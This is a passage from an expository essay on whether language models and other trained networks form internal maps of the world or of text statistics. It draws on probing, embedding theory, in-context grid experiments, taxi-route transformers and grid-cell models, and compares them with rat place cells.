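Some questions about the hippocampal map may have no answer. For example, co-firing could represent absolute distances or only relative ones, and both may explain the rat's success equally well. Shea also asks whether place cells work like names for particular places or more like the word "here", in which case the map is of whatever places are around the animal now. He leaves open whether the question makes sense for such a simple system.

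This matters for the rat with one map for two identical rooms. The map confuses two places if the rat's cells work like names, but it is correct in either room if they work like "here". If the food is always in the same corner of both rooms, the rat's success in finding it gives us no reason to prefer either interpretation. If the food were in different corners and a faint smell distinguished the rooms, the rat could do better by learning to tell them apart, and its cells might then come to represent two sets of places. But if nothing the rat does has ever depended on which room it is in, there may be no fact about whether its map is wrong.

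## Do language models map the world or the statistics of text?

Unlike a rat, which walks through the room that its cells might model, a language model trained only on text has no direct contact with the places the text describes. It is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Yet Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, extracted a recognisable map of the world from the activity inside such models.

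Gurnee and Tegmark gave existing language models, mainly from the Llama-2 family, the names of 39,585 places, including Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St Peter's Basilica. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers saved the numbers for the last token of each name, trained a probe on some of the places and tested it on the rest. A probe is a simple model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. Theirs multiplied each number by a fixed weight and added the results to estimate latitude, then did the same with other weights for longitude.

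The main measure was $R^2$, the share of variation in the true coordinates that the probe's estimates explain. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for guessing the average location every time. The probe scored 0.911 on the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, and 0.881 on the smallest, with 7 billion. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did only slightly better. The probe's score on the largest model was only 0.359 for places within New York City.

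Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but they also described how a probe could mislead. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. The probe could then give each country's signal a weight equal to that country's latitude, and its estimates would form a map even though the model had none. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose estimates landed closer to its true location than its own estimate. In the largest model, this share was 7% when the probe had trained on the country and 16% when it hadn't, compared with 50% for random guesses. Estimates for the left-out countries tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because a model that recorded continents and regions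 as well as countries might produce the same result.

Even if a language model has a real internal map, that map could represent either geography or co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. People mention Memphis and Nashville together partly because the cities are close, so a table of how often city names appear together is already a rough map. The same ambiguity arises when a rat explores an open box, because the order of its experiences mirrors the layout of the floor.

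### A map from newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested how well the locations of 50 large US cities could be recovered from ordinary text. They used samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. Their method gave two cities a high similarity score if their names appeared in similar contexts, even if they never appeared in the same paragraph. They then placed the cities on a plane so that higher scores corresponded as closely as possible to shorter distances. The correlation between this layout and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

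News stories often open with a city and its state, which might have produced the result. So the researchers also counted how often two cities appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.56 for 28 students in Memphis who marked the cities on a nearly blank sheet.

Turning the layout from the newspapers upside down would have left all its distances unchanged, so the method couldn't distinguish north from south. Gurnee and Tegmark's map has north at the top, but their probe learned that orientation from the true coordinates they trained it on. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) goes further, concluding from language data that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory.

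The newspaper layouts were much cruder than Gurnee and Tegmark's map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) made a fairer comparison by repeating their analysis on static word vectors. A word's static vector is a list of numbers, the same in every sentence, that summarises which other words tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places that share a name, reached 0.79. On the same places, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model scored about 0.9. Its typical error was also smaller, at 760 kilometres compared with 2,450 for the article vectors.

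Most of this accuracy comes from getting the country right. Always guessing the average location for a place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, the estimates from every model and every set of vectors were worse than guessing the average. He concludes that accurate decoding can't distinguish a model of the world from a rich set of word associations.

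But one of his own tests gives more support to a map. He removed everything in Llama-2's activity that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably neglected this finer layout because nearly all the variation in coordinates is between countries. When he also removed the part shared with static word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains some of the layout within countries, and most of it isn't in those vectors. It might still come from richer word associations.

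More recent models are also less accurate at finer scales. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time and the city 13%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 23%. This is only weak evidence against an internal map, because there are far more cities than countries, so cities would be harder to identify even with a good map.

### Why the months form a circle

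Word statistics evidently contain a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape that such a map should take inside a model. The theory starts with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a simple language model learns for each word.

Let $P_i$ be the probability that a word picked from the text is word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this chance level:

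$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry in the matrix is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, −0.67 if half as often, and −2 if never. Earlier work had shown that training a word embedding model roughly amounts to finding this matrix's strongest eigenvectors. Each word's embedding lists its value in each of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the size of the corresponding eigenvalue. The eigenvectors therefore show how the embeddings are arranged.

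Karkada and colleagues then assume that, within a family of related words, co-occurrence depends only on distance:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\tilde C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the word's position, such as a month's place in the year or a city's place on the map, and $\tilde C$ is any suitable function of distance. For the months, this means that January is as strongly linked to February as June is to July or December is to January. Real text comes fairly close to this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average entries for months the same distance apart accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs.

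The months make a ring of twelve. As an invented example, suppose the entry for a month with itself is 1, and that the entries halve with each month of separation, down to 0.016 for months half a year apart. Call the entry for months $d$ apart $C(d)$. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month $m$ the height $\cos(30^\circ m)$, a wave that goes round the year once. Applying the matrix replaces each month's height with a sum of all twelve heights, each multiplied by the $C(d)$ for its distance. As in the ring of twelve rooms, the heights on either side of a month combine neatly: those of the months $d$ before and $d$ after it add up to $2\cos(30^\circ d)$ times its own height. The month opposite has the same height with the sign reversed. The matrix therefore multiplies every month's height by the same factor,

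$$\lambda_1=C(0)+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)-C(6)=1.98,$$

which makes the wave an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Waves that go round twice, three times and six times are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.98, 0.61 and 0.33, so the slowest waves are the strongest.

Karkada and colleagues' formula makes the first two numbers in each month's embedding

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_1}{12}}\;\big(\cos 30^\circ m,\ \sin 30^\circ m\big)=0.575\,\big(\cos 30^\circ m,\ \sin 30^\circ m\big).$$

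January is at (0.575, 0), April at (0, 0.575) and July at (−0.575, 0), and the twelve months form a circle. The next two numbers trace a smaller circle twice a year, so January and July fall at the same point. Plotting one of these numbers as a height above the first circle bends that circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle. The coordinates follow the same waves as the eigenvectors of the successor representation for a ring of rooms, because in both tables an entry depends only on how far apart two items are.

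The predicted circle of months appears in word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Historical years form an open curve in both, as the theory predicts for a timeline with two ends. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The main patterns varied gradually across the country, and the trained models had similar ones. This match is looser than the one for months. The researchers compared the patterns by eye and left out Gemma's strongest one because it mainly picked out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

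The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover coordinates. Latitude increases steadily from south to north, and a weighted sum of a few slow waves approximates a steady increase well. Adding faster waves makes the approximation more accurate. The probe can therefore recover latitude even if no single number in the model represents it.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings. Large language models also adjust each word's representation to its context, which the theory doesn't cover, so the match between the theory and the circle in Gemma is an observation rather than a proven result.

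### Removing the links between months

If the circle came only from sentences such as "the course runs from January to March", removing those sentences should make it disappear from the embeddings. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months appear together. In practice, they set every matrix entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. Deleting the sentences would have pushed those entries towards −2 and changed the counts for the other words in those sentences.

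The circle survived with the months in the right order, and the similarities between the months' embeddings came close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had erased. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, and each word's embedding had 1,000 numbers. Embeddings with 25,000 numbers would have room to reproduce the erased entries too, but shorter ones keep only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix. Pairs of months account for 144 of its 625 million entries.

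The strong patterns survive because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues built a small matrix from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the links between months erased, and still recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead didn't work. The researchers had picked seasonal words whose embeddings closely tracked the months, so ten typical words would do worse. Randomly chosen words also helped, but it took more of them to reach the same accuracy.

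They explain the result with a model in which the time of year affects how often each word appears. Suppose a word's frequency rises and falls as a cosine over the year, from 80% above its average at the peak to 80% below it six months later. Take two such words, and suppose that at any given time of year, whether one appears has no effect on whether the other does. Averaged over the whole year,

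$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=1+0.32\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between their peaks, with the year as a full circle. Words that peak together appear together 32% more often than chance, and words that peak six months apart do so 32% less often. Nothing links them except the season, yet their co-occurrence depends only on the distance between their peaks, as the theory assumes.

### Text or calendar?

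The case for text is strong. The derivation uses only word counts, and where the text and the calendar differ, word embeddings match the text. "May" is off the circle because it is also a common verb, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they looked for the circle in word embeddings. The timeline of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The calendar would not explain these kinks, since those years were no longer than others.

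The kind of text also matters. Several large language models arrange stars and constellations according to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues found that four stargazing books, totalling 131,000 words, contained enough information to reproduce a rough version of this arrangement. A general text 130 times longer contained no detectable trace of it, mostly because it used the same words for other things. The researchers' simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would match the arrangement in one of the language models.

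But the statistics have this form because of how the world is. People write about skiing in December because that is when there is snow, at least in the northern hemisphere. Erasing the links between months left the circle intact because the season still affected thousands of other words. A model that compresses these patterns into a few numbers ends up with something very close to the time of year. Gemma also does better than word embeddings on "May". When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, "May" moves back towards the circle as the text passes through the layers, but a sufficiently detailed record of how people use the word in different contexts could do this too.

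A circle can arise without a physical cause such as the seasons. Storan and colleagues also analysed the chords in 371 chorales by Bach, and the chord embeddings formed the circle of fifths, an arrangement familiar from music theory. The same mathematics applies, but these statistics come from how Bach composed.

### Where a structure came from and what it models

A structure's origin and its target can be different, so the derivation doesn't settle what the circle's target is. Even if the circle comes from text statistics, it may be a model of something else. Suppose someone who has never left home draws a map of a coast entirely from sailors' letters. If a captain steers by the map, its target is the coast, and leaving out a reef is an error even if no letter mentioned it. The same omission is not an error if an archivist uses the map to guess which ports appeared in the torn part of a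 letter, because the target is then the letters.

The opposite inference is no better. The seasons shaped the statistics of text, and those statistics shaped the circle, but this doesn't mean the model uses the circle to represent the seasons. The seasons also shape tree rings, and trees don't use their rings to represent anything.

*Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012) found that word statistics also recover the layout of Tolkien's Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so these statistics couldn't have come from travel through it. They come from a text that Tolkien wrote with a geography in mind. Someone who used the layout to answer questions about the story would still be using it as a map of Middle-earth.

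Similar probe results can also come from different kinds of training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models tuned on descriptions of locations. Some were given the latitude and longitude as text beside each description, while others received the location only as a continuous code. Probes recovered coordinates from the second group about as well as from the first, and often better. Accurate decoding therefore doesn't show how a model learned its map, let alone what the model uses it for.

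On Shea's account, the target depends on which match explains the system's success, so we need to know what a language model's task is. Williams looks for that task in the model's training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write. The first stage of training rewards only predicting text, so "Warsaw" would still be a success by that standard. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers. If the raters reward true answers, the facts about Poland become part of what explains the model's success.

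Gurnee and Tegmark studied base models, which had been through only the first stage. By Williams's standard, text statistics are the better candidate for the target of the maps they found, if the models use those maps at all. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that decoding a location from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, but researchers can test this by intervening on the spatial directions in the network. Suppose a company then trains such a model to give correct directions between places, and the model does so by using the map it already has. The map would still have come from predicting text, but its target would now be geography. However, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If none of them had heard about Kraków, the second stage would favour "Warsaw" too.

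If two places are close together but rarely appear in the same text, such as towns on opposite sides of a closed border, a map of geography should put them side by side and a map of co-occurrence should put them far apart. The model needs geography to estimate the distance between the towns, but co-occurrence is more useful for predicting which town a local news story will mention next.

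## What do networks trained on routes and sequences represent?

Researchers can put a network in a situation more like that of a rat exploring a box by giving it only a sequence of states or moves. They also know exactly what structure produced the sequence, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving one square at a time, and gave the list of visited words to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt never mentioned a grid. For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activity in a late layer over the word's recent appearances, and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot had no clear order when the prompt was short, but looked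 like the grid when it was long. The model's training was already over, so this arrangement came entirely from the prompt.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the days of the week, placed in shuffled order around a ring. The days still formed a circle in their usual order in the two strongest directions, and the shuffled ring appeared in the next two.

To measure how well the activity fitted the grid, they used

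$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activity for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 for all others. $E$ is low when neighbours have similar activity. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first finds the structure and then uses it to predict.

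Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Some of them form induction circuits, which copy earlier sequences. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the prompt, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a walk on a grid, any word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid step. The intact model put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. This fell to about 40% when Arditi switched off the 32 heads that most clearly did the copying, and to about 30% with the 32 that most clearly attended to the previous word switched off instead. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%.

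The heads that look back could also produce the grid. They mix information about the previous word into the activity for the current one, and in this walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random list of numbers, $e_i$, and added the average of its neighbours' lists once:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j.$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. That single step was enough to make the grid appear in the plot.

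This happens because, for a random walk, multiplying by the table of one-step probabilities, $T$, averages over neighbours. The mixing step therefore multiplies the lists by $I+T$, the first two terms of the series for the successor representation with $\gamma=1$. If $T$ multiplies a wave by $\lambda$, mixing multiplies it by $1+\lambda$. In the earlier ring of twelve rooms, the slowest wave grows by a factor of 1.866, while the wave that alternates between neighbouring rooms disappears. The plot then shows mostly slow waves, which on a grid are gradual changes from left to right and from top to bottom.

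One round of mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of words to appear, because the heads that look back are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which the model's built-in bias toward slow patterns makes its activity converge on the shape of the graph.

The grid is more than a by-product, though. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the three directions that contained most of it, and the probability the model gave to valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions made no difference, so the model seems to do part of its copying through the directions that contain the grid.

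### Is it a map of the grid or of the walk?

On a random walk, one word can follow another in the text exactly when the two are neighbors on the grid. But Park and colleagues found that the plotted grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which they attribute to the walk visiting the central words more often. The layout of the grid alone wouldn't produce that distortion.

A better test requires an answer that a model can work out from the grid but can't copy from the word pairs. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave four openly available models a walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "go to the word two rows down". The two words in each example never occur next to each other in the walk, so copying can't supply the answer. On a four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. Some scored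 over 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The models' activity for the words was also less grid-like in the examples than during the walk.

Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert", although 40% is far better than guessing among 16 words. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better when the words were arranged in a line but poorly when they were arranged in a grid.

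In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models use both copying and a real grasp of structure. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in separate sets of directions in the model's activity. They think copying alone would have blended the shapes. They also took late-layer activity from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt ending in the same word. The predictions shifted towards the word's neighbours on the grid, including ones that had never been next to it in the ring prompt. However, those words may well have been next to each other in the grid prompt, and the model may already have copied its prediction by that late layer. The experiment shows that this activity affects the output, but not that it contains a grid.

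On Shea's account, the transitions between words are a better candidate than the grid for what the model represents in this task, because they directly explain its success at predicting the next word. The grid's layout explains that success only because it determines which words can follow which. The grid would be the better candidate if a model reliably used it to find the word two rows down.

### A successor representation inside Llama

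If the model represents transitions, it might record only what comes next, or it might add up visits further ahead, as the successor representation does. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in Llama 3 70B. They used the graph from Schapiro and colleagues' picture experiment, which has three clusters of five states, and replaced the pictures with words. Each prompt contained 401 words from a random walk on the graph, and the model's predictions were about as good as possible after about 100 steps.

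Llama represents each token in each layer as 8,192 numbers, and a single quantity is often spread across many of them. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites these numbers as a list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. It computes the features $z$ from the activity $h$, then tries to rebuild the activity from them:

$$z=\max(0,\,Wh+b),\qquad \tilde h=W'z+b'.$$

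Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $W'$ and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ to make $\tilde h$ close to $h$, with a penalty for too much total feature activity. To keep the penalty low, the autoencoder has to represent each moment with a few features, which often makes those features easier to interpret.

Demircan and colleagues compared these features with two simulated learners, one that counted transitions to estimate $T$ and one that learned the successor representation by temporal-difference updates. The best feature correlated with the successor representation at 0.62 and with the transition table at 0.49. The gap was larger for learning signals, where the best correlation was 0.60 with the temporal-difference error and 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each word was under the transition table.

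They then switched off the feature that best matched the temporal-difference error. Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was 25%, since every word has four equally likely successors. The clusters in Llama's activity also became distorted, and later features correlated less well with the successor representation.

Earlier in the paper, Llama had to earn points by making two left-or-right choices in a row. One feature in Llama correlated at 0.58 with the error signal of a simulated reward learner. When the researchers switched it off, Llama earned fewer points and its choices resembled the learner's less. Switching off the feature in that layer least correlated with the error signal did not reduce the resemblance.

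This is good evidence that Llama uses information about more than the next step, but that information could be about the past rather than the future. In this graph, every word has four neighbours, so a random walk has the same statistics forwards and backwards. The expected number of future visits to a word, with later visits counting less, therefore equals the expected number of past visits, with earlier visits counting less. A fading trace of the words Llama has just read would on average match $M$ as well as a forecast would. The heads in Arditi's experiment show that language models do mix in information about earlier words. The temporal-difference error is similarly ambiguous, since it tends to jump when the walk enters a new cluster, which is also when a word is least like the ones before it.

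### Taxi directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of codes for the origin and destination, then moves such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks.

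All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Almost all of their predicted moves were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from each network's activity more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise be drawn. Even the map for the network trained on random walks had flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

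They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with the legal move it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of moves, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 66% of the time, down from 99%. When they replaced 10%, that fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its moves. These networks failed even though the city had not changed, whereas the rats that Duvelle and colleagues tested with locked doors adjusted within minutes to actual changes in the available routes.

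A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests a trained network's underlying assumptions by repeatedly training it further on small, made-up datasets and examining how it generalises from them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits, for instance, should generalise in ways that fit Newton's laws. The follow-up found signs that networks tend to treat states as alike if they allow the same next moves. Such a network would treat two distant crossroads as much the same if a taxi could go in any direction from both.

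### A good map and a poor sense of position

A network can give bad directions because its map is wrong or because it loses track of position on a correct map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity of the network trained on random walks to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting pattern identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

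The network also uses these patterns. In one test, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real intersection with the one for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the move that would have been right from the inserted intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they inserted patterns for random intersections. In another test, they inserted an intersection's pattern and then gave the network a legal move. For 76.6% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most.

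The second test matters more for Shea's account. The swap shows that the network uses the match between one pattern and one place, but in a map, the relations among places must also affect what happens next. In the second test, a pattern and a move together activated the pattern for the place at the other end of the street.

The bad directions come mostly from overlap among these patterns. The network stores 4,516 of them, but about 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. Far into a long ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and a pattern for the wrong intersection can outweigh it. The network then chooses a move that would be legal somewhere else. This was more likely in Vafa and colleagues' tests because the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides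 without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

This undermines another of Vafa and colleagues' tests. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, but the network often accepted a journey after one route and rejected it after the other. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs, including 94 that had failed the test. In every pair, the network placed the end of both routes at the right intersection.

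The other two networks seem to lack a map. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Both had learned which direction the destination was in. A network trained only on efficient trips can apparently navigate using the direction of the destination and familiar routes, much like Tolman's rats with strip maps.

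The better network mainly maps the possible moves. Intersections with the same legal moves have more similar patterns than intersections that are close together. Beckmann and colleagues think this similarity protects the network, because a taxi that mistakes one intersection for another may still make a legal turn. A linear formula can also recover almost exact latitudes and longitudes from the patterns, but the researchers haven't shown that the network uses them. The network's compass does represent something spatial, the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, the network's moves stayed legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations. The network therefore seems to combine a map of possible moves with a sense of direction, neither of which is a map of distances.

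### Grid cells by design

Other researchers have trained networks to do path integration, which means tracking position from speed and direction, and looked for units that resemble brain cells. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported grid-like units in such networks. If training on a task produces grid-like units, grid cells in the brain might serve that task.

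Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explained when this happens. Their networks had to output the activity of simulated place cells rather than coordinates. According to their theory, the network's internal units take on the strongest waves in these training targets. If the targets look the same everywhere in the room, a wave's strength depends on its wavelength but not its direction. Requiring the units' activity to be positive then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice.

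The shape of the targets decides which wavelength wins. As an invented example, suppose each simulated place cell has a central bump of width $\sigma$, surrounded by a broader ring of inhibition. Subtracting a bump of width $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ with the same total volume produces this shape. The strength of a wave with wavelength $2\pi/k$ is then proportional to the square of

$$F(k)=e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma^2k^2},$$

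which is largest at $k=1.18/\sigma$. The lattice's firing spots are then about $6.2\,\sigma$ apart. With $\sigma$ at 10 centimetres, the spacing is 62 centimetres, well within the range that Hafting and colleagues recorded in rats. With $\sigma$ at 5 centimetres, it is 31. Without the inhibitory ring, the second term disappears and the broadest waves are always the strongest, so the targets favour no particular spacing.

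Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) made this the basis of a critique, *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different designs and targets. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Those units depended on targets with a particular shape, including the inhibitory ring. The width the researchers chose for the targets set the lattice's spacing. Networks trained to output plain coordinates or ordinary bumps didn't produce the lattice.

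Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicted these results, since lattices appeared under exactly the conditions it specified. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it concedes that the task doesn't explain the lattice, because networks can learn to track position with or without one. Dorrell and Whittington likewise accept that path integration favours grid cells only with further assumptions. We could learn more about the brain from these networks if there were independent evidence that real place cells provide targets of the required shape.

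Place-like units can also depend on the network's design. *Decoding the Cognitive Map* (Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, 2024) trained a network without giving it place cells to copy. A fixed formula estimated the network's position by averaging the locations where each output unit was most active, giving more weight to the more active units. The output units each came to fire in one part of the room, units earlier in the network became tuned to boundaries, and the place-like units remapped between environments. No grid-like units appeared. Training did not specify where the output units should fire, but the formula works best when each is active only near its own centre, so training favours units that resemble place cells.

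A network that develops grid-like units may not need them. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells* (2023) removed different units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on units that fired in stripes across the room, while the units that looked most like grid cells were not crucial.

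## Which tests could identify a network's target, and when do they fail?

Williams proposes testing whether a network models geography or co-occurrence by using cases where the two disagree, such as towns on opposite sides of a closed border. Researchers alter the network's activity so that its internal geometry matches the real map more closely, then do the same for co-occurrence and compare how much each change improves the network's performance. If the network relies on geography, there should be a layer where pushing the activity towards the map helps more than pushing it towards co-occurrence. Pushing it away from the map should also do more harm than pushing it away from co-occurrence.

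Williams expects such disagreements to be common. People probably write "Australia" near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" near "Lagos" more often than near its capital, "Abuja".

The test builds on Shea's idea that the best candidate for the target is the one for which a close match matters most to success. Shea warns that a test of this kind "may be empty, indeterminate, or of little practical use", so it helps to start with a case where the test would work.

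### Four pairs of cities

Suppose we measure the distance between two cities' patterns of activity on a scale from 0 to 10. On a map of geography, nearby cities would be 2 apart and distant cities 8 apart. On a map of co-occurrence, cities would be 2 apart if texts often mention them together and 8 apart if they rarely do. Suppose also that where the two maps disagree, the network's distance is 5, halfway between them.

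| Pair | On the map | In text | Distance now | After a push towards geography | After a push towards co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring towns that share a newspaper | Near | Often together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Towns on opposite sides of a closed border | Near | Rarely together | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Rival capitals on different continents | Far | Often together | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Two small ports with no connection | Far | Rarely together | 8 | 8 | 8 |

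Only the border towns and the rival capitals are informative. Both pushes change those two distances by 3 units, so a difference in the pushes' effects can't come from one push being larger.

Suppose the network was trained only to predict the next word. We can then measure its success by the average probability it gives to the word that actually comes next in new texts about these cities, say 40%. If the push towards geography raises this to 43% and the push towards co-occurrence lowers it to 36%, geography is the better candidate for the target. The reverse result would favour co-occurrence. If neither push has any effect, the network probably doesn't use these distances in that layer. If both pushes lower the score, we can't tell whether the network predicted best with its original mix of the two or the pushes disrupted something else.

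A map could beat co-occurrence even when the score depends on predicting text. Williams points out that a network could predict text by first representing the facts and then working out what a particular writer would say about them, even a writer who knows little geography. The map would help with a weather report about a storm crossing the closed border, because the next town mentioned is probably the one just on the other side, although few other texts mention the two towns together. A story about a merger between banks in the rival capitals would favour co-occurrence. The test texts therefore have to be a fair sample of what the network was trained to predict, because a collection of weather reports would favour the map.

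The test also assumes that later layers respond to relations among the cities' patterns, and Williams cites some evidence for this from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a list of numbers to its activity, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model was processing "China" produced "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases. The model seems to use a fixed offset between countries and capitals, at least some of the time, but the experiment doesn't show whether the offset represents a political fact or a pattern in how people write.

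### Pushing cities towards their true locations

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out half of such a test on two fairly small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activity. They then used the probes to work out how to change the activity to move the estimate closer to the city's true location or farther from it.

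In one experiment, a separate classifier predicted the city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy rose when the researchers pushed activity in earlier layers towards the true location, fell when they pushed it away, and didn't change when they added random noise. When they pushed Tokyo's activity towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its prediction.

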